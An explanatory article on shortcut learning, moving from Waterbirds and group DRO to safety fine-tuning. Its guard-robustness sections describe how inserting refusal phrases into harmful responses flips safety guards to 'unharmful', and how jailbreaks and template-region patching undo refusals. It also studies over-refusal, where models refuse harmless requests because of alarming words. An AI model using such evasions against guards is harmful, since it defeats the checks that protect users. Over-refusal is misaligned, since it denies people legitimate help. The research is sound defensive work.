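# Training interventions that recover weakly learned features behind dominant shortcuts

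## Shortcuts, weakly learned features and safety fine-tuning

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model bases its decisions on a surface property of the input that happens to predict the right answer in the training data. An image classifier may respond to water instead of the seabird it was meant to detect, and a chatbot may refuse a question because it contains the word "exploit". Researchers have proposed several changes to training that make such a model rely more on the intended property. They include spectral decoupling, which penalises over-confident outputs; retraining on the examples that a first model gets wrong; reweighting the last layer of a finished network; and latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity while it trains. Much of the evidence comes from image and text classifiers with one known shortcut. Safety fine-tuning, the further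 training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, can also produce shortcuts, but it is much less clear how well the same methods work there.

### Birds and backgrounds

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a new background. A classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds appear against forest.

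| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the four group sizes but assigns them to the wrong groups. The correct assignment follows from the 95% rule and from Sagawa and colleagues' remark that waterbirds on land are the smallest group.

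The background here is the shortcut, or cue, a surface property that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. The bird is the intended feature, the property the trainers want the model to base its decision on. Each cell of the table is a group, the set of all examples with the same label and cue value. The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are counterexamples, because their cue points to the wrong label. A rule that uses only the background would still classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly, but would get every counterexample wrong.

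Average accuracy therefore hides the problem, so researchers instead report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network the standard way, by minimising the average loss over the training set (empirical risk minimisation). It reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on the worst group. It had classified essentially all its training images correctly, including the rare counterexamples, but had not learned a rule for them that carried over to new images.

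### An alarming word and a refusal

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes safety fine-tuning in nearly the same terms. It splits a prompt into its intent, which determines whether the request is harmful, and superficial cues that correlate with refusal in the training data. Some cues are words such as "vulnerability" or "exploit". Others are formatting, meaning the role markers and other text that a chat template puts around the user's message.

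If the cue is the word "exploit" and the intended feature is harmfulness, requests fall into the four groups as follows. A request to break into a stranger's server with an exploit is harmful and contains the word. A request to explain how a published exploit works, so that an administrator can patch against it, is harmless but also contains the word. A harmful request may not contain the word, and most harmless requests don't. A model that bases its refusals on the word fails on the two groups where the word and harmfulness don't match. It refuses the administrator's request, which is over-refusal, and answers the harmful request that doesn't contain the word.

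Training data can easily teach this rule. Safety fine-tuning commonly pairs harmful queries with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that the model picks up whatever linguistic cues accompany those refusals, including harmless phrasing. Direct tests are needed to show how strongly finished models depend on such cues.

### The benchmarks

Besides Waterbirds, four data sets recur in the literature. Sagawa and colleagues set up two of them, CelebA and MultiNLI, in their current form. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, where the label is blond or dark hair and the cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model has to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second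 sentence. According to Kirichenko and colleagues' group counts, about three quarters of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions.

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in colours that correlate with the label, and researchers can set the strength of the correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues use a version with five classes and five colours. CivilComments contains real online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the cue is a mention of one of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, female or Black.

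A gain in worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is weak evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) lists the accuracy of a standard-trained model on all 16 of the benchmark's overlapping groups. The worst group is toxic comments that mention Christians, at 57.4%, against 96.3% for harmless comments that mention them. If reading identity words as toxic were the model's only problem, harmless comments with those words would have the lowest accuracy instead. Toxic comments are rare in the training set, and the model misses many of them. The identity cue does seem to cause some errors, since accuracy is only 74.6% on harmless comments that mention Black people. Liu and colleagues add that balancing the two labels does about as well on this benchmark as a method built to handle groups.

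### Group DRO, the reference method

The method with which most papers compare themselves is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Standard training minimises the mean loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the mean loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss on one example and n_g is the number of training examples in group g. Sagawa and colleagues solve this by keeping a weight for each group and updating it during training. At each step the algorithm draws an example, raises its group's weight in proportion to the exponential of the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and then updates the model with a step size that depends on that group's weight. As a result, groups with high loss come to dominate training.

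With ordinary training settings, group DRO fails because a large network can drive its training loss to almost zero in every group, leaving almost no loss to reduce in the worst one. On CelebA, group DRO and standard training both scored 41.1% on the worst group under these settings. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needs strong regularisation, meaning constraints that stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly. With a much larger penalty on the size of the weights, group DRO reached 86.7% on CelebA, while standard training under the same penalty fell to 37.8%. On MultiNLI the penalty did not help, but stopping training early did.

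The usual points of comparison, as Liu and colleagues collected them in *Just Train Twice*, are these:

| Benchmark | Standard training: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

The worst-group accuracy of standard training on Waterbirds, the usual baseline, varies with tuning. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% in their first experiment, *Just Train Twice* reports 72.6%, and Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%. A method's reported gain can therefore change by more than ten points depending on which baseline is used.

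Group DRO's main drawback is that someone must know the cue and label every training example with it. The labels need not be perfect. When Sagawa and colleagues reran CelebA with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 78.9%. But lipstick is a good proxy for gender, and the researchers chose it knowing that gender was the cue.

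### Logits, the last layer and hidden activations

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers inside the network are called hidden activations. The activations that enter the last layer, written h, form the representation that the network bases its decision on. In the classifiers above, the last layer computes a weighted sum, z = Wh + b. Its outputs z are the logits, raw scores that a further function turns into probabilities. A language model works the same way, with one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary.

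A binary classifier needs only one logit, z. If the label y is +1 or −1, the margin is m = yz, which is positive when the model is right and large when it is confidently right. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the strength of the training signal from one example is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of zero and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a cue has given most examples a large margin, little signal remains for learning any other feature. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation.

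### How safety fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form. Trainers collect prompts with the responses they want, refusals for harmful prompts and helpful answers for harmless ones, and adjust the model to make each response more probable, token by token. For a prompt x and response y the loss is

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_θ is the probability the model gives to the next token. Refusals tend to open with the same few stock phrases. Any cue that predicts the phrase brings the loss down fast, as Liu and colleagues point out in *DeShortcut-Align*.

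Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs. For each prompt the data contain a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, perhaps a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where π_ref is a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was before this stage, σ is the function that maps a logit to a probability, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The bracket behaves like a margin, and the training signal fades as it grows, just as it does in a classifier.

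In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and a reward function scores them. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. These groups are unrelated to the groups in Waterbirds. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far the model changes. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero. A model that refuses all harmful training prompts because of one alarming word therefore gets full reward on them and no further signal about intent. Only harmless prompts containing the same word, scored for helpfulness, would expose the mistake.

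### Absent, underweighted or outvoted

When a model follows a shortcut cue, the intended feature may be in one of three conditions. It may be absent, meaning that the hidden activations carry too little information about it. It may be present in the activations but hardly used by the last layer. Or it may already push the output in the right direction, but less strongly than the cue pushes it in the wrong one. "Weakly learned" covers all three, and worst-group accuracy alone does not distinguish them. Researchers can partly distinguish them by removing the cue from the input without retraining, and by fitting a new last layer on examples where cue and label are unrelated.

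| Condition of the intended feature | Cue removed, no retraining | New last layer on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Still wrong | Still wrong |
| Present, underweighted | Still wrong | Mostly right |
| Used, outvoted | Mostly right | Mostly right |

Kirichenko and colleagues ran both measurements, though they did not draw this distinction. Their Waterbirds results with a pretrained network look like outvoting. The standard-trained network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with normal backgrounds and 93.7% when the same birds were shown on plain grey. For a network trained without any counterexamples, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. They also found that the logits for a full image are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird adds 2 to the waterbird score and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network gives the wrong answer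 even though it has recognised the bird.

Their composite images are an example of the underweighted case. Each has an easy digit (0 or 1) on top and a harder one (7 or 9) below, and the lower digit sets the label. When the upper digit matched the label in every training image, the network relied on it entirely and scored 0% on mismatched test images. A new last layer trained on the same activations reached 99%. Part of that gain is because features for one pair of digits work fairly well for another; a network trained on the upper digits alone reached about 92% by the same procedure.

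The closest example of an absent feature is Waterbirds without pretraining. A network that starts from random weights has 4,795 images to learn what birds look like, and with a new last layer it reached only 53.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% with pretraining. Low accuracy after refitting the last layer does not prove that the information is missing, since a weighted sum may fail to extract it. Removing the cue from test images can also mislead, because the altered image may still favor one class. Kirichenko and colleagues note that an image with the upper digit blanked out may look more like a 1 than a 0.

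The condition limits what a remedy can do. A new last layer can strengthen bird features or weaken background features, but it cannot supply features that the network lacks. Training the whole network with extra weight on counterexamples can build a missing feature if the data contain enough counterexamples. A penalty on large logits can stop a cue from dominating the other features, but when the cue and the intended feature agree on every example, the labels don't indicate which one the trainers meant. One model may also be in different conditions for different inputs, so a remedy may work on some counterexamples but not others.

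### From a classifier to a text generator

Unlike a classifier, which gives one label with a single margin, a language model gives a sequence of tokens, each with its own set of logits. A refusal can be worded in thousands of ways, so there is no single logit for "refuse" that a penalty could act on or a new last layer could replace. Researchers have to choose a substitute, such as the probability of a stock opening phrase or another model's classification of the finished text, and a method may improve the substitute without improving the behaviour. Safety guards avoid this difficulty because they are separate models that classify prompts or responses as harmful or not.

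The benchmarks also come with group labels. Their designers chose the background as the cue, recorded it for every image and balanced the test set accordingly. Safety data have no such labels. A developer can list alarming words as possible cues, but may not think to list the chat template. If every training prompt uses that template, there are no harmful prompts without it, so group DRO has no examples in that group to reweight.

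Starting points also differ, though the difference is not simply between training from scratch and fine-tuning. Much of the theory and many digit experiments start from random weights, while the usual Waterbirds and CelebA networks start from a model pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A language model has had far more pretraining, which makes an absent feature less likely and the other two conditions more likely. Comparing Waterbirds networks with and without pretraining supports this, but only by analogy, because those networks classify images of birds. Pretraining also makes the last layer harder to replace. A bird classifier's last layer does one job and can be discarded, but a language model uses its last layer to produce every token, so a change that fixes refusals also affects arithmetic, translation and everything else the model writes.

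## How to test whether a safety-tuned model relies on a surface cue

A developer who suspects a shortcut has to name a possible cue, which in a vision-language model might be something in the image, and test for it. A sensible first step is to count how often the cue and the label occur together in the training data. The developer can then change the cue in test examples without changing their content, and repeat the change with control phrases that should make no difference. The last step is to check whether the model's hidden activations carry the intended feature.

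*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports counts, insertions and controls for safety guards that classify responses. The suspected cue is a refusal phrase in the response, such as "I cannot fulfill your request." Such a phrase doesn't guarantee that the response is safe, because a response can open with one and then give the harmful instructions.

### Counting cues and labels

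Two common training sets for guards, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, record both whether a response is a refusal and whether it is harmful. Among responses to harmful prompts, the counts are:

| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A rule that checked only for a refusal would correctly label 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. WildGuardMix has no harmful responses that contain a refusal, the most important kind of counterexample, so group DRO would have no such examples to reweight.

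Feng and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how developers build such data. Developers often get unharmful responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without safety training. A third data set, Aegis2, adds 5,200 synthetic safe responses that offer other help, explain the possible harm or steer the conversation elsewhere. These additions make a refusal less necessary for the unharmful label, but they don't include harmful responses that contain a refusal.

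If a cue appears much more often with one label than another in the training data, this shows only that a model could lower its training loss by using the cue. Most real refusals are harmless, so a guard model should treat a refusal phrase as some evidence that a response is harmless. The phrase should not override harmful text that follows it, and only a test of the trained guard model can show whether it does.

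### Inserting refusal phrases

Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families. Their main test set, WildGuardTest, has 282 harmful responses. They inserted three refusal phrases, one at a time, between sentences, and left every original word in place. Their measure is the share of harmful responses for which at least one phrase turns a correct verdict into a wrong one:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\max_{p \in P} F_p(x)$$

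D is the set of harmful responses and P is the set of phrases. F_p(x) is 1 if adding phrase p changes the guard's classification of x from harmful to unharmful, and 0 otherwise.

WildGuard-7B, a guard trained on WildGuardMix, caught 67.38% of the harmful responses before any insertion. Putting the phrases at the start of the response flipped its verdict on 37.72% of all the harmful responses. Only responses it had already caught could count as flips, so the phrases flipped about 56% of those.

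Any inserted sentence might disturb a classifier, so the researchers ran the same test with three control sentences. These check whether a stock opening (announcing the requested information), safety vocabulary (remarking that the topic involves safety considerations) or irrelevant text (stating that Paris is the capital of France) has the same effect. On WildGuard-7B, the controls caused failures on two of the harmful responses (0.71%).

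| Guard | Training data | Refusal phrases | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | Undisclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Undisclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
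| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The gap between the two columns measures reliance on refusals better than the failure rate alone. It is 0.3 and 1.4 points for the two Aegis2 guards, and about two points, or six responses, for the 8B versions of LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard. A developer who tested only the refusal phrases would conclude that all four guards rely on the shortcut, even though the controls produce nearly the same failure rates.

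The phrases also cause failures when they appear in the middle or at the end of a response. On a second test set, Aegis2 Test, a refusal at the end caused failures on 59.39% of harmful responses for WildGuard-7B and 39.09% for LlamaGuard3-1B. These figures are harder to interpret because the reported controls cover only the start of a response.

The failure rate varies widely with the cue's wording. For WildGuard-7B, the fragment "I cannot" caused failures on 4.63% of responses, the full sentence "I cannot fulfill your request" on 21.35%, and the same sentence with an apology in front on 37.72%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the guard responds to how completely a phrase expresses a refusal. Their other phrasings fit this conclusion less well. "I cannot provide information or guidance on this topic" is a complete refusal, yet it caused failures on only 7.12%, the same as a bare "I apologize."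 The main phrases came from the most frequent refusals in WildGuardMix, so familiarity with particular strings probably explains part of the effect.

A test needs more than one phrase. GuardReasoner-1B's failure rate rose from 9.96% with one phrase to 21.71% with three and 28.11% with six. A low failure rate on a short list may just mean that the list missed the phrases the guard is sensitive to.

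Five of the guards also classify whether a response is a refusal. If the inserted phrase simply made them misclassify the whole response as a refusal, their harmfulness and refusal outputs should change together. When the harmfulness output flipped, the refusal output also changed in 61.6% of cases for WildGuard-7B but only 18.6% for Qwen3Guard-8B. The remaining flips, where only the harmfulness output changed, don't fit this explanation.

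Feng and colleagues compared the small and large versions of three guard families over two test sets and three positions. On average, the small version's failure rate was higher by 6.27 points for GuardReasoner, 7.46 for LlamaGuard3 and 7.00 for Qwen3Guard. However, the large version of LlamaGuard3 failed more often at the start of responses in Aegis2 Test, as did the large version of GuardReasoner at the end of responses in WildGuardTest. Size can't be the main factor across families, because the 7B WildGuard did far worse than either of the 1B guards.

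### What the comparison between guards leaves open

The guards with the most lopsided known training data fail most, and the guards trained on Aegis2 data hardly respond to the cue. This pattern is consistent with the imbalance causing the shortcut, but it doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in their base model, training procedure and definitions of harm. For example, GuardReasoner, unlike WildGuard, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Also, only the developers know the training distributions of four of the nine guards.

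Feng and colleagues did not retrain any guard on altered data. A direct test would train the same base model twice with identical settings, once on WildGuardMix plus extra ordinary harmful responses, and once on WildGuardMix plus the same number of harmful responses that contain refusals. If only the first model failed when refusals were inserted, the imbalance in WildGuardMix would be the cause. A third version trained with Aegis2's varied safe responses would show whether diversity is enough to prevent the failure without direct counterexamples.

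### Switching off the components behind the shortcut

The same researchers also tried a repair that sets some of the guard's trained weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They attached a gate to each attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) and to each neuron in the layers between the attention layers. Each gate is either open or shut, and training adjusts only the gates.

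The training objective compares two versions of the guard. One uses only the components with open gates and must reproduce the original guard's normal outputs. The other uses only the components with shut gates and must reproduce the mistaken verdicts that refusal phrases cause. A penalty keeps the number of shut-gate components small. After training, the researchers remove these components permanently, so the repaired guard needs no extra compute to run. Each mask needed at most 300 pairs of a response and a phrase that fooled the guard, plus 150 ordinary examples to protect the guard's ability to recognise real refusals.

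They applied this to seven guards and left out the two trained on Aegis2 data, which had little to repair. On WildGuardTest, the mean failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard-7B's fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. Training used phrases only at the start of responses, but the failure rate also fell for phrases in the middle (from 7.66% to 2.28%) and at the end (from 12.17% to 2.82%). On BeaverTails, which they had not used to train the masks, the mean failure rate for phrases at the start fell from 17.00% to 4.00%. The two GuardReasoner models still had the highest rates, 11.70% and 8.51%.

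Most guards lost little general accuracy after masking. The mean F1 score, which combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 75.26 to 74.96. In some guards, however, the balance between those two shares shifted. LlamaGuard3-1B caught 77.30% of harmful responses after masking, up from 64.18%, while its F1 score fell slightly. Those figures imply that the share of its alarms that were correct dropped from about 70% to 56%. Some of its apparent resistance to refusal phrases may therefore come from labeling responses harmful more often in general.

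The results also depend on which components are gated. In WildGuard-7B, gating only neurons reduced the failure rate to zero but lowered the guard's F1 score from 75.85 to 41.56. Gating only attention heads preserved accuracy but left the failure rate at 16.01%. Gating both was needed to keep failures low and preserve accuracy. The method also requires the cue to be known in advance, because it learns from examples in which the cue causes the guard to make errors.

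### Planting a correlation on purpose

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples, trained otherwise identical models on each version and compared their accuracy on normal test data. They tested nine patterns and three training methods on Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, which gave 162 trained models. The methods were supervised fine-tuning, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

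The tasks are answering questions about a document, doing school arithmetic, and writing under constraints such as a maximum sentence length. None of them concerns safety. Some patterns add an irrelevant feature, such as a date or the word "number", to every preferred answer. Others narrow the data, so that every correct sum lies between 1 and 5, or every preferred answer to a document question is "no answer". The table gives mean accuracy over the three model sizes, at 10% and then at 90%.

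| Task and pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: dates | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: answer late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
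| Documents: "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Writing: tiny vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |
| Writing: sentence length and fixed endings | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Writing: banned word and fixed endings | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO do better in arithmetic and supervised fine-tuning does better on documents. That is mostly true of the accuracy levels, but DPO was the steadiest method overall between 10% and 90%, with no loss larger than three points. On documents, DPO lost 2.5 points with "no answer" and 0.4 points with late answers, while supervised fine-tuning lost 35.7 and 11.9.

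DPO may have been steady because it changed the models less. The researchers ran supervised fine-tuning for three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, but ran DPO for only one pass at 0.000003. DPO's scores on documents stay near 30% whatever the pattern, as one would expect if the training had little effect. To credit the method itself, researchers would need to compare the two at equal amounts of learning.

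Accuracy can also miss cue use in generated text. A model can learn to put a date in every answer and still answer correctly, so the flat results for words and dates don't show that the models ignored those patterns. A follow-up test would count the unnecessary dates. The equivalent experiment for safety fine-tuning would be to plant a harmless word in 10% or 90% of the refused prompts, then add that word to ordinary requests and count the refusals.

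### Probing for the intended feature

Insertions and planted patterns show what a model does. A linear probe tests what information its hidden activations contain. Researchers freeze the model, record the activations h for many labelled prompts and fit a small classifier to them:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Only w and b change. This is the same as fitting a new last layer, except that researchers can take h from any layer and any token.

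If a probe does well on new prompts, a weighted sum of the activations can recover the label, but the model may not use that information. The probe can also learn a shortcut. If every harmful prompt in its training set contains "exploit", it may learn to detect that word instead of harmfulness. Test cases are therefore informative when the cue and the intended feature disagree.

Language is one possible confounder. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions, to three models and eight languages. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, directions that predict harmful answers lay close to directions that encode the prompt's language, especially in the late layers. In Gemma-2-9B they were largely separate. Switching off the safety directions also affected which language the models answered in. A probe whose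 harmful examples are mostly in one language could therefore partly detect the language.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at cases where harmfulness and refusal disagree. They used group averages instead of a fitted probe. For Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they averaged the activations of harmful prompts that the model refused, and of harmless prompts that it answered. They then scored each new prompt by its similarity to the two averages:

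$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

Harmfulness and refusal coincide in both averages, so those prompts can't be used to tell which of the two the activations encode. The researchers therefore scored harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, both kinds of prompt mostly fell on the side that matched their harmfulness, but at the last token of the chat template, just before the response, they fell on the side that matched whether the model refused.

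Llama 3 refused to answer a prompt asking for the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". On average, the activations at the end of such over-refused prompts resembled those of harmless requests, and the refusal signal appeared only afterwards. This is good evidence that over-refusing models do represent harmlessness. It is not conclusive, because the harmful and harmless prompts mostly come from different collections, and the averages may also reflect differences in style.

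Zhao and colleagues tested whether the model uses this representation by steering it, which means they added the difference between two averages to the activations of harmless prompts. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction raised refusals to as much as 94%, and adding the refusal direction from the end of the template raised them to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on refusals in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

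Both directions can cause refusals, so the researchers designed a task that separates them. They appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless prompt, the harmfulness direction pushed the reply towards "Certainly", while the refusal direction left it at "No". These results would be expected if the harmfulness direction made the model treat the prompt as harmful and the refusal direction only made it more inclined to say no. They are much stronger evidence that the directions represent different things than similarity scores alone would be.

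Averages can also serve as a classifier. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, Zhao and colleagues built one they call Latent Guard, which gave these results on prompts that the models themselves had handled wrongly:

| Model | Refused harmless prompts classified as harmless | Answered harmful prompts classified as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
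| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The evidence is therefore stronger for over-refusal than for harmful prompts that the models answer. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the answered harmful prompts look harmless by this measure. The researchers describe their work as an existence proof for models of this size and note that Latent Guard can fail on prompts unlike those used to compute its averages.

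### The chat template as a place where refusals form

The position of the refusal signal suggests that refusals may depend on the chat template. Zhao and colleagues removed the template text after the user's instruction and reran harmful prompts. Refusals fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The models still refused most of the prompts, so they don't depend entirely on the template. The removed text also marks where the assistant's turn begins, so removing it may confuse a model in ways unrelated to safety. Replacing it with a different, equally clear marker would control for this.

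Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied the same dependence in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran a harmful prompt, replaced some of its activations with those from a harmless prompt of equal length, and measured the change in the probability that the model complies:

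$$\text{effect} = P(\text{comply} \mid \text{harmful prompt, patched}) - P(\text{comply} \mid \text{harmful prompt})$$

Replacing activations in the template region raised compliance more than replacing those in the instruction, even though the harmful words stayed in the prompt. Attention also shifted towards the template when the models processed harmful requests. Leong and colleagues found that common jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) disturb the information about harmfulness that probes can read at template positions. When the researchers used these probes to detect harmful content during the response and corrected the activations, attacks succeeded much less often.

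Some of the patching effect would appear for any decision, since the template sits directly before the response and gathers information from everything earlier. The template also accompanies harmless prompts, so a model can't use its presence to decide what to refuse, as it could with a word like "exploit". The weakness is that the template is always present in safety training, which gives the decision one consistent place to form. An attack that disturbs that place can undo the refusal even though the harmful request is still in the prompt.

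### Matching results to the three conditions

Feng and colleagues count a response as a guard failure only if the guard classified it correctly before they inserted the phrase, so in these cases the guard uses the intended feature but the cue outweighs it. Their test does not cover the 32.6% of harmful responses that WildGuard-7B missed without any inserted phrase. To find out why the guard missed those, a developer would need a probe. If the probe separated them from unharmful responses, the guard would have the information but give it too little weight. If the probe failed, the information might be absent.

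For a chat model that over-refuses, the simplest check is to rewrite the prompt without the alarming word, for example by changing "sever my employment" to "leave my job". If the model now answers, the word had outweighed a correct reading of the prompt. If it still refuses but a probe of its activations classifies the prompt as harmless, the model represents harmlessness but gives it too little weight. If it still refuses and the probe also fails, that feature may be absent. Zhao and colleagues' measurements make absence unlikely for most of the over-refused prompts they tested, and rewriting those prompts would show which of the other two explanations applies.

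Fine-tuning can also move a model into the underweighted condition, in which a feature such as harmfulness is still present but no longer controls the response. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful prompts, but the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction barely changed.

Harmful prompts that the model answers and Latent Guard classifies as harmless are the best candidates for cases where the model lacks the feature. Persuasive rewordings of harmful requests are also candidates, since Latent Guard caught only 41.6% of them in Llama 2, 65.0% in Llama 3 and 75.0% in Qwen2. However, Latent Guard relies on similarity to an average, which is a crude measure. A fitted probe can weight each activation separately and might detect some of the prompts that Latent Guard misses, so a developer should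 try one before concluding that the model lacks the feature.

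## Spectral decoupling, a penalty on confident outputs

Spectral decoupling adds a penalty on the model's squared logits to the training loss. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) proposed it for networks that learn one strong feature and then stop learning others. It takes about one extra line of code and needs no second model or group labels during training. The penalty can help when the training data contain examples on which the shortcut fails, but if the shortcut predicts every training label, the penalty does not generally favor the intended feature.

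### How a confident cue uses up the training signal

With two classes and the usual loss, gradient descent moves the parameters θ for one example in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \ell = \sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

The first factor is the strength of the example's training signal, which is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.993 at a margin of −5. The second factor is the direction that raises the example's margin.

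Suppose the cue is right on 95 of 100 training examples and wrong on 5, and the model has so far learned only the cue, with margins of 5 and −5. The 95 examples pull with a combined strength of only 0.64, so the model can learn little more from them about the intended feature, even though they all contain it. The 5 counterexamples pull with a combined strength of 4.97, so some signal remains. But a large network can memorise the 5 counterexamples, and then their pull also fades.

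### What the theory proves

Pezeshki and colleagues analyse very wide networks, whose logits change almost linearly with the parameters during training. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime. The logits are then z = Φθ, where each row of Φ holds the derivatives of one example's logit with respect to every parameter. Multiplying each row by its label, +1 or −1, and applying a singular value decomposition gives

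$$Y\Phi = U S V^\top$$

Each row of V^⊤ is a feature in the paper's sense, a direction in parameter space. These features may not correspond to anything a person would name, such as the background of a photograph. The singular value s_j is the strength of feature j, and u_ij is its weight in example i. The model's response to feature j is r_j = Σ_i u_ij m_i.

Feature i starves feature j if making feature i stronger lowers the trained model's response to feature j:

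$$\frac{d r_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

The star marks the value at the end of training. The paper proves in its second theorem that this happens with two features when the first is stronger and the examples mix the two slightly. The proof assumes a linearised network, two classes, cross-entropy loss with a little weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights), and a matrix U that differs from the identity only by a small rotation. The theorem doesn't establish that the stronger feature is the cue, or that the trained model will fail on counterexamples.

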